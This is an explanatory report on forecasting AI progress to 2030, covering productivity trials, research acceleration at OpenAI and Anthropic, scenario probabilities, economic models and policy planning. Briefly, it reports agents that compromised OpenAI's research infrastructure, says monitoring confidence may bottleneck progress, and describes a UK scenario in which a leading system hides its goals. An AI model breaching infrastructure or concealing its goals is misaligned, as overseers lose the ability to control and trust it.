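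The people in METR's trial were experienced developers of open-source software (software whose code is public), although Hobbs and colleagues call them "experienced AI developers". All three results measure how fast people finish programming tasks rather than AI research itself, and faster programming is only the first step in the loop.

The three results disagree, and the OECD paper does not settle why. One plausible explanation is that the developers in METR's study knew their code so well that explaining a job to an assistant and checking its answer took longer than doing the job themselves. If so, the slowdown should shrink as assistants need less explaining and checking.

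METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 developers from the first and 47 new ones. They had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones.

The trials report their results in different ways, so the table converts each result into a speed relative to working without AI. For example, a job that takes 30% less time is done 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast.

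| Trial | Reported result | Speed relative to no AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Accenture and a third company | 26% more tasks | 1.26 | |
| Trial that also tested maintainability | 30% less time | 1.43 | |
| METR, early 2025 | 19% more time | 0.84 | 0.72–0.98 |
| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | 18% less time | 1.22 | 0.92–1.61 |
| METR, from August 2025, new developers | 4% less time | 1.04 | 0.92–1.18 |

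Both of the later intervals include 1, so the second trial by itself does not show that AI helped. METR still thinks developers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than those a year earlier, mostly because of what they said in interviews.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

The bigger problem with the second trial was that it missed many developers and tasks. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some. Of those who joined, 30–50% told METR that they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20 hours alone.

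Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten jobs that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, three would take an hour each and the other seven would go 4% faster. If the developer submits only those seven, the trial measures a speed-up of 1.04. Across all ten jobs, AI cuts the total from 100 hours to about 70, a speed-up of 1.42.

Becker and colleagues also report that some developers did unrelated work while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count, and that one developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers, and that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much that benefit has grown.

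People also choose different work when they have AI. In May 2026 METR distinguished between the speed-up on the tasks people used to do, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. For example, a researcher might spend 30 hours a week on experiments and 10 on charts, then get an AI tool that makes charts ten times faster. Her old week's work now takes 31 hours, a speed-up of 1.3. If she still spends 10 hours on charts and makes ten times as many, her week's work would have taken 130 hours without the tool, a speed-up of 3.25. But if nobody needed the extra charts, her work is worth hardly more than before.

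METR also surveyed 349 technical workers that month, and their median estimates put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these gains. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI made them faster when it actually made them slower.

### Comparing one model with another

Since few programmers are still willing to work without AI, METR has begun comparing people who use different models. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Because METR chose the task, participants could not withhold the tasks that suited AI best.

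Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large difference between two models released within months of each other. The comparison does not include any speed-up from Opus 4.6 over working by hand, so the total benefit of Fable 5 could be larger.

Fable 5 users reached a given result 1.8 times as fast, but they did not necessarily achieve 1.8 times as much in a day. Shortening a script's running time usually gets harder as the easy changes run out, so their lead after eight hours may have been small. The pilot also measured speed on only one task, which had a clear score, rather than on research as a whole. That task does bear directly on research, since faster scripts free chips for other experiments.

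A rougher comparison from ordinary software work had a very different result. A US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, and most of its users in Anthropic's coding tool had to go back to Opus 4.8 for about two and a half weeks. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) describes how Yining Hua of Harvard used the interruption as a natural experiment. The rate at which developers got changes accepted into their projects barely moved. Five other model upgrades in 2026 did not reliably increase it either, but starting to use a coding agent at all made a much bigger difference.

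These results can both be right. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so Fable 5 had a smaller lead over it. A count of accepted changes also doesn't measure their size or difficulty, and developers may have put off their hardest jobs for two weeks. But Amdahl's law also predicts this finding if the slow part of software work is deciding what to change and having colleagues review it. A better model would then speed up writing the code without shortening the wait for review.

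### What changed inside OpenAI

Evidence on whether faster tasks make research faster has to come from inside the companies that build frontier systems. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

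Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, and the median researcher, ranked by use, was spending more than $600 a day on them at list prices. By October that median was $2,400, according to OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day.

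Spending and agent hours measure the inputs to research, so an agent that works all night on a bad idea adds as many hours as one that works all night on a good idea. These measures show that researchers find agents worth using, or at least that the company lets them use as many as they like.

Working without human help, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46% in October. The success rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

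How much time this saves depends on how long researchers spend checking the agents' work and redoing failed attempts. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher has to redo every failed attempt from scratch. The average task would take 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours at March's success rate and 2.1 hours at October's. Under these assumptions, doubling the success rate raises the speed-up from 7% to 42%, so agents may seem barely useful for a long time and then quickly become very useful. If checking took an hour and a half, however, the October agents would save no time.

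In OpenAI's September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with unclear outcomes. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote, and people still set priorities and chose which results to pursue. Planning is therefore a good candidate for the share of work that AI leaves untouched.

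OpenAI counted experiments as a measure of research itself. In August 2026 the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But its stock of chips had also grown a lot, and more chips allow more experiments with or without agents. OpenAI accepts that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as these figures. It expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the work that is hardest to automate, and it expects compute to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

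Compute is probably already scarce, because when an interruption in August freed up chips at OpenAI, researchers found other uses for most of them within days. OpenAI had early evidence that its GPT-6 Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so it restricted where the model could run. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models for certain training work fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of that capacity straight to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

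The episode also suggests that difficulty monitoring agents could slow progress, apart from any limits on compute or ideas. In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Pachocki, expects progress to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If developers cannot tell what their agents are doing, they may have to limit what the agents are allowed to do.

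### Faster growth in capability at Anthropic

Finishing tasks faster and running more experiments don't guarantee better models. METR's study of Anthropic is the most direct attempt so far to measure whether capability itself is growing faster. From August to October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on model performance, training compute and staffing, along with employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

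METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times and a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. That baseline is longer than the one in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which compares the recent pace with a year earlier. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

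The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If 80% is right, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, instead of 2 times, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. With the lower estimate of 1.4 times the old rate, which includes other companies' models, that factor is about 1.3.

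Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The share due to AI is therefore the least certain number in the study and the one that matters most for the feedback loop.

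Progress in AI capability seems to have sped up by more than work on single tasks did in most of the trials. This is odd because bottlenecks, if they matter, should shrink the effect at each step from tasks to research to better models. Timing explains some of the gap, since the trials covered tools from 2025 or earlier and METR studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's researchers also have early access to its models and may use them better than volunteers do. But part of the acceleration may have another cause, such as better training data or a run of good ideas. New chips and research that began two years earlier may also explain much of the sharp improvement in OpenAI's pretraining losses in 2026.

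METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz concludes that simple extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. Cotra, who did not work on the study, writes that if the acceleration compounds, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra also believes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires a doubling of pace that is plausibly due to AI. That is a reasonable reading of the central estimate, but it is far from certain because the interval starts at 1.3, which is below a doubling.

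Amdahl's law is a reason to distrust both extrapolations. AI could make Anthropic's research 1.7 times faster by doubling the speed of 80% of the work, or by making half of the work five times faster. Progress today would look the same in both cases, but if AI never speeds up the rest of the work, research can become at most three times faster than it is now in the first case and 20% faster in the second. METR did not find a bottleneck, which favours the higher limit, though a bottleneck is hard to see until the work around it has sped up.

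Tracking how researchers spend their time would give better evidence. If they spent more and more of it waiting for chips or deciding what to try next, while agents finished everything else almost at once, the speedup would be near its limit. If AI also began to choose good experiments, the share of work it doesn't speed up would shrink and the limit would rise. So far, AI seems unable to run the whole research process. Epoch AI has a test for this called InnovationEval, and in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Owen answers no, based on early results.

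OpenAI's March 2028 deadline for an automated researcher would leave 28 months until mid-2030. If the researcher arrived on time but half of the work stayed as slow as before, those months could bring at most as much progress as 56 months of research without AI. That would put AI more than two years ahead of Progress Continues. If only a fifth of the work stayed slow, they could bring up to 140 months of progress (almost twelve years), which might well be enough for Progress Accelerates.

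## Whether the scenarios should carry probabilities

By late 2026 the four scenarios no longer look equally likely. AI has passed the Progress Stalls curve for software, and METR's findings at Anthropic make a feedback loop more plausible. But Hobbs and colleagues had reasons for leaving readers to judge the odds.

### Why the study gives no odds

The OECD paper doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, on the grounds that the returns to scaling, the supply of compute and the arrival of new ideas are too hard to predict for anyone to estimate the likelihoods accurately.

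The scenarios are also poorly suited to probabilities, which must add up to 100% across outcomes that exclude one another. These four do not cover every possibility, and one can follow another. If AI advances quickly until 2027 and then reaches a plateau, that could count as Stalls, Slows or Continues. Assigning probabilities would first have required clear boundaries between the scenarios, such as a list of the indicator scores that count as "slowed" in 2030.

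The interviews could not have supplied probabilities either, because the authors asked the nine experts what performance they expected, not how likely each outcome was. The experts' answers fell between Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but all nine thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some expected fairly slow progress until 2030 and the AI abilities described in Progress Accelerates in later decades.

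The experts expected quick gains in mathematics, programming and other well-defined reasoning, in agents that use a computer on someone's behalf, and in systems that combine text with images, video and sensor data. They expected robotics, creativity and open-ended social work to take longer. They had little confidence about when any particular ability would arrive, and they warned of developments that nobody had thought of yet.

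Some of the uncertainty in the scenarios depends on people's choices. For instance, the four scenarios differ in how much human help AI systems need, which is partly up to the systems' designers. Government policy also matters, so a probability for Progress Accelerates would have to include a guess about whether the governments reading the study will slow AI down.

### The case against leaving them out

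"Plausible" could mean a 40% chance or a 1% chance. Hobbs and colleagues keep a scenario if the evidence is "insufficient to discount" it, which is a low bar for any technology five years ahead. The UK government defends scenarios without probabilities by arguing that planners facing deep uncertainty do not know even the range of possible outcomes, and that more data or calculation cannot fix this. That is a good reason not to publish a figure like 17%, but a weaker reason not to state a rough minimum, such as one in twenty. Without a minimum, it is unclear why the study includes a plateau but not a decline in AI ability after a war over chip factories.

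Giving the scenarios equal space can also make them seem equally likely. Each has the same headings, a table of scores and two variants, so a reader with no other information might give each one 25%. Scenario planners reply that they choose scenarios for their usefulness. When British officials made their first AI scenarios in 2023, they took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, and experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. Choosing for diversity tends to favour unusual futures over likely ones, so the number of pages a scenario gets doesn't show how likely it is.

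Hobbs and colleagues could easily have prevented this misreading by stating in the executive summary that the experts' expectations lay around the two middle scenarios. They report this near the end of the study, but in the summary they write only that the experts agreed that none of the four could be ruled out. A minister who reads only the summary won't learn which scenarios the experts expected.

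The hardest objection to answer is that a range from a plateau to superhuman AI will contain almost any outcome, so hardly anything could prove the study wrong. The OECD can reply that it never offered the scenarios as predictions, and that individual parts of the study can be proved wrong, as its plateau for software was. But both replies leave the range as a whole close to untestable.

Kokotajlo and colleagues took the opposite approach in *AI 2027*. They wrote one concrete story and aimed for predictive accuracy because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to be true but provides specific hypotheses, even if any particular one is unlikely.

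AI 2027 was detailed enough for Lifland and Kokotajlo to check their own predictions against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their story, which they later raised to about 75% on preliminary data. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65%, the story's move from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. A range of scenarios that already includes every pace of progress can't be corrected in this way.

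Odds would make the four scenarios testable too. Forecasters often use the Brier score:

score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + (p₃ − o₃)² + (p₄ − o₄)²

Each p is the probability given to a scenario, and each o is 1 for the scenario that happens and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. Someone who gives every scenario 25% scores 0.75 whatever happens. Someone who gives Stalls 10%, Slows 35%, Continues 40% and Accelerates 15% scores 0.52 if progress continues and 1.12 if it stalls. A single result in 2030 would be weak evidence of anyone's skill, though, because good forecasters are sometimes unlucky. Smaller questions that have an answer every year give far better evidence.

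### Surveys that give odds for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and tests how accurate their forecasts are, has asked for the odds of three speeds of AI progress. Its researchers and several university economists ran one survey from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. The institute's summary, which has the same title, gives the average odds that each scenario will best match the world in 2030. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests.

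| Group | People | Slow | Moderate or rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 39% | 61% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 38% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45% | 55% |
| General public | 401 | 41% | 59% |

The economists divided their 61% into 47% for moderate progress and 14% for rapid progress.

These scenarios resemble the OECD's but do not match them exactly. The slow one, in which AI is "a capable assisting technology for humans" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026), sounds like Progress Slows. None of the choices was a stall, so anyone who expected one had to pick slow progress as the nearest match, and the 39% covers both Progress Stalls and Progress Slows.

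The moderate scenario overlaps with two of the OECD's, Progress Slows and Progress Continues. Its AI completes coding tasks that would take a person five days (about 40 hours), a length the Progress Slows curve reaches in 2029. But its other capabilities fit Progress Continues better: robots navigate homes and do basic chores, and AI runs research laboratories with some human help. Recent models already complete some software tasks that would take a person about a working week, so part of the moderate scenario has arrived four years early.

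The rapid scenario goes further than Progress Accelerates, because its robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people, while most robots in the OECD's scenario still lag behind human workers. If software were brilliant and robots could do complex jobs, but less well than people, the OECD would class the result as Progress Accelerates, while a survey respondent might call it either moderate or rapid. The 14% is therefore only a loose estimate for the OECD's fastest scenario.

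The institute also runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first results. The average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

Those percentages estimate what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so they are not ordinary probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critical forum post, reproduces the question, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the result in the same terms. An answer of 23% could come from someone who sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everybody recognises it, or equally from someone who is sure that 2030 will be ambiguous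 and that about a quarter of the panel will call it rapid. The critic also considers even the slow scenario extremely ambitious. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, a critic acknowledges that the institute agreed to clarify that the odds were for the best match.

An average also hides how much people disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts. If the OECD published probabilities, it would need to show the spread as well as the average.

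### Forecasts with dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's April and May 2026 forecasts of when AGI would exist. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to beat nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. This standard is close to the mental abilities in the OECD's main Progress Accelerates scenario, but that scenario also requires robots that can handle complex tasks in many industries.

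The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the expert gave a 25% chance that this agreement would come by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. This implies roughly a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25) of agreement by 2039, and a lower chance by 2030.

The same panel answered a narrower question about METR's software tasks. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. The OECD's 80% curve starts at 26 minutes, so it must double a little over four times to reach eight hours. It does so in spring 2028 under Progress Continues and in autumn 2029 under Progress Slows. On software, the superforecasters' forecast resembles Progress Continues, and the experts' is at least as slow as Progress Slows.

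Lifland and colleagues gave much higher odds in November 2026. They estimated a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. Apart from robotics, Progress Accelerates requires roughly the same level of ability, so the chance they give AI of reaching it by 2030 must be even higher.

| Question | Who answered | When | Chance |
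|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress best matches 2030 | 69 economists | October 2025 to February 2026 | 14% |
| Share of the panel that will call progress rapid in 2030 | AI experts | 2025 | 23% |
| AGI by 2039 | AI experts | April to May 2026 | about 20% |
| AI above top experts before 2028 | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 35–65% |

The panel's two answers are hard to reconcile. Its experts expected almost a quarter of their colleagues to choose rapid progress as the "best match" for 2030, yet they later gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, although the rapid scenario sounds at least as demanding. The "best match" wording explains some of the gap, because a scenario can be the closest match even if the world falls well short of its description. The wording of a question seems to affect the answers about as much as the experts' beliefs do.

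The panel and the AI Futures Project also differ for other reasons. The project expects a feedback loop in AI research, and METR's study of Anthropic influenced its November forecast more than any other source. Its methods give arrival dates for a superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. As Tadepalli points out, the METR study provides no evidence about the step from better AI research to superiority in every field, so the two groups could agree about the pace at Anthropic and still disagree about the odds.

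These forecasts also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August the group reported only slightly shorter timelines in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. By November all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

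Probabilities printed in the OECD study in February 2026 would have been out of date by the end of the year. That is an argument for publishing them separately and revising them often, while keeping the scenario descriptions the same.

### How good the forecasts have been

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed that anything these heads promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

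Expert forecasts have sometimes underestimated AI progress. When the panel's survey began on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that AI completed 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier paper which found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks.

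In 2025 the median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems worth $1 million each. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year. AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026.

Raising every forecast by the same amount in response would be a mistake. Most of these misses concern mathematics, software and benchmarks, where a computer can check the answer and AI improves fastest. They are weak evidence that the panel is also too cautious about negotiation, learning on the job or household robots, all of which matter for the OECD's faster scenarios. Five groups of forecasters have come to expect AGI sooner in recent years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and none of their forecasts looks especially reliable.

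### The British scenarios

The UK government published its own five scenarios for 2030 on 15 June 2026 and treated their likelihood as outside the project's scope. Its Government Office for Science developed them with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry. The scenarios combine three paths for AI capability with five other uncertainties: security, adoption, job losses, global cooperation, and who controls and can use the best systems.

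| British scenario | AI progress | Nearest OECD scenario | What else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Progress Slows | Organisations limit AI's autonomy, growth barely rises and job losses stay contained |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Progress Slows | Many companies and countries compete, freely downloadable models nearly catch up and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Progress Continues | People stay involved in most tasks, new jobs appear and the economy booms |
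| Transformation Economy | Continues | Progress Continues | Companies replace many office workers and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | Progress Accelerates | An arms race pushes safety aside and the leading system hides its goals |

None of the five British scenarios is a stall, since even the lowest capability score stands for systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. In both slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI outperforms experts in software engineering and writes nearly all code. AI companies go through a temporary market correction in Slow Burn. The British slow scenarios therefore start from a higher level than the OECD's Progress Slows, and their slowdown comes later.

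The British team still made a judgement about likelihood when it left out a scenario in which AI progress stalls. One of its main findings is that capabilities "will continue to increase", and it writes that AI systems will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030. Anyone who selects scenarios has to decide which futures are too improbable to include. Stating the reasons would let readers challenge that decision.

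The overlap between the OECD and British scenarios is not independent support for either set. The description of robots in the British scenario Take-Off matches the OECD's sentence about robots in Progress Accelerates almost word for word. The AI Security Institute helped develop the British scenarios, and one of its staff was among the nine experts the OECD interviewed.

The British scenarios' main advantage is that they show how the same AI can lead to different societies. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but one brings a boom with many new jobs and the other brings recession-level unemployment. Karger and colleagues similarly found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expected different rates of progress. In their rapid scenario,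 the economists' 80% range for annual American growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Even perfectly accurate probabilities for the OECD's four scenarios would leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

### Odds for what follows from each scenario

Forecasters can also estimate how much outcomes would differ between scenarios without agreeing on how likely each scenario is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance by 2030 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years if progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid.

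Combining these risk estimates with odds for the scenarios shows how precise the odds need to be. Suppose rapid progress has the economists' 14% chance and carries a 1% risk, and the risk is 0.08% in every other case. The total risk is 0.14 × 1% + 0.86 × 0.08%, or about 0.21%, and two-thirds of it comes from the scenario that the economists considered least likely. Rapid progress would account for almost four-fifths of the risk at the panel's 23%, and two-fifths at 5%. A planner concerned with this risk could safely ignore rapid progress only if its chance were far below 1%. For such a planner, knowing roughly that Progress Accelerates has at least a one-in-twenty chance would be almost as useful as an exact figure.

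## What preparing for every scenario asks of governments

The OECD study's policy advice is a single sentence at the end of its conclusions. Hobbs and colleagues write that policymakers "should consider the full range of possible AI trajectories by 2030" so that they can capture AI's benefits and manage the effects of continued or stalled progress. In the executive summary, they write only that policymakers "could consider" the four scenarios.

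The study gives no procedure for preparing for every scenario and does not rank policies, so a ministry could follow its advice literally by discussing the four scenarios and changing nothing. An earlier OECD paper, *Steering AI's Future*, does address method and calls for rules that governments can adapt as AI changes. It was written by Perset, Aranda and Rispal, two of whom also co-wrote the scenarios study.

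The scenarios also describe only what AI can do. A labour ministry needs to know how many people will lose their jobs, which depends just as much on how employers use AI. The ministry has to estimate the job losses under each scenario itself before it can test a policy against all four.

### From AI ability to jobs and wages

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built such a link for the United States in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published the model in September, though the authors write that the views are their own. Like the OECD, they give no probabilities. Their three scenarios differ from the OECD's because each combines an assumption about AI's abilities with assumptions about how widely people use it and how much it disrupts work.

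The economic gain depends on the product of three numbers: the share of all tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks for which people use it, and the productivity gain from each use. In mid-2026, before the scenarios diverge, AI can affect 14% of tasks and people use it for 10% of those, or about 1.4% of all tasks.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
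| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI's tasks done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

Under modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. The GDP gain is roughly in line with earlier OECD estimates, so a finance ministry that relies on those estimates is effectively planning only for the modest scenario. Under substantial change, AI raises annual growth by an average of about two percentage points from mid-2026, and employment in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) falls by 4%.

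Under extreme change, the economy grows by 15% a year by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive occupations employ 62% of American workers, so unemployed cognitive workers alone would make up about 11% of the workforce.

Labour's share of national income falls in all three scenarios, and in the extreme one it drops from 60% to 45%. But the economy in that scenario is 32% larger than it would be without AI, so labour's 45% equals about 59% of the economy without AI. Workers as a whole would therefore earn about as much as they would have without AI, and owners of capital would receive almost all of the extra output. Wages for cognitive work would be 11.5% lower than without AI, while other wages would be 34% higher.

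Growth this fast could raise a lot of tax revenue to support displaced workers, as NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) points out. On these figures, however, a government that mainly taxed wages would collect little of that revenue. It would have to raise the money from profits and other capital income, and tax systems take time to change.

The model can also quantify Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption. If AI could affect half of all tasks, as in the extreme scenario, but people used it for only a fifth of those, it would do 10% of all work, less than in the substantial scenario. AI in laboratories could therefore reach the capabilities described in Progress Accelerates by 2030 while the economy still looked fairly ordinary.

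The model is better for comparing assumptions than for predicting what will happen. Its values for 2030 are assumptions, and it leaves out recessions, financial crises, catastrophes and rapid advances in robotics. It also leaves out much of the feedback between AI and research, so Korinek and colleagues consider its effects on innovation a likely lower bound. Readers can enter their own numbers in an interactive version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

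The timing may matter more to governments than any single figure, because the three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. AI's small effect on employment so far is consistent with both the modest scenario and the first stage of the extreme one. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), though other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

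### Testing one policy against several futures

The UK government published practical guidance with its own scenarios for 2030, and most of that guidance would work equally well with the OECD's scenarios. It recommends three kinds of exercise.

In a stress test, officials test one policy against every scenario. They ask what would help or hinder it in each, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to start, stop or change today to keep it working. Actions that help in several scenarios become priorities. The British team left new UK policies out of its scenarios so that officials can add one and see what difference it makes.

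In backcasting, officials choose the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, separating what the government controls from what it can only influence. This is useful for considering whether a policy makes one of the scenarios more likely, which stress tests tend not to cover.

The third exercise adds a sudden shock. For example, officials could ask what would happen to a benefits office that relied on one foreign AI model if it lost access overnight. The interruption to Fable 5 in June 2026 suggests that such a loss is plausible.

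A policy that works in all four or five scenarios might still fail in a future that falls between them. Robust decision making, a method from the study of deep uncertainty, uses a computer to generate thousands of futures. Analysts then look for policies that do well in nearly all of them and study the futures in which each policy fails. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a forum post, recommends this over preparing extensively for the one to three futures that seem most likely. The Anthropic Institute's model would suit the method, since ten values for each of its three main numbers would give 1,000 futures.

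### Limiting harm without predicting it

The *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, supported by the Montreal research institute Mila, starts from possible harm rather than scenarios. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé summarise it in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an OECD blog post of 4 December 2026 that gives their own views, not the OECD's.

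Officials usually assess a risk by multiplying how likely an event is by how bad it would be. For many AI risks, they can't estimate either with confidence. They know, for instance, that AI can help with some parts of a cyberattack, but not how much more frequent or severe attacks will become. The guide therefore advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and stay able to adapt as they learn more.

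A health ministry could apply this advice to hospitals without forecasting AI progress. It could replace outdated software, keep the hospitals' networks separate so that an attack on one would not disable the others, and employ people who could change the security rules within weeks. Criminals already attack hospital networks, so these measures would be useful even in the Progress Stalls scenario. They are therefore easier to justify than measures that help only if AI becomes far more capable.

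The three authors also warn that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to prevent harm. Meanwhile, firms are adopting AI whether or not governments have decided how to respond. The share of firms using it in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

### Agreeing in advance what would change the plan

Governments can postpone part of a decision if they settle beforehand which signals they would act on. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* takes this approach by tying its proposals to the unemployment rate. At 10%, the company would prioritize more generous unemployment insurance, with extra help for the industries affected. At unprecedented levels, it would propose lasting income support for a large share of the workforce, perhaps through a basic income or a national wealth fund, and new taxes to pay for it. These measures depend on better economic statistics, as Windfall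 Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* notes.

Unemployment is easy to understand, but it's a late signal. AI has to improve, employers have to adopt it, and people have to lose their jobs and fail to find new ones before the rate rises. The share of freelance projects that AI completes would give an earlier warning, and so would a fall in hiring for the jobs most exposed to AI. But these warnings are more likely to be false alarms, because AI may be able to do a job long before employers use it for that.

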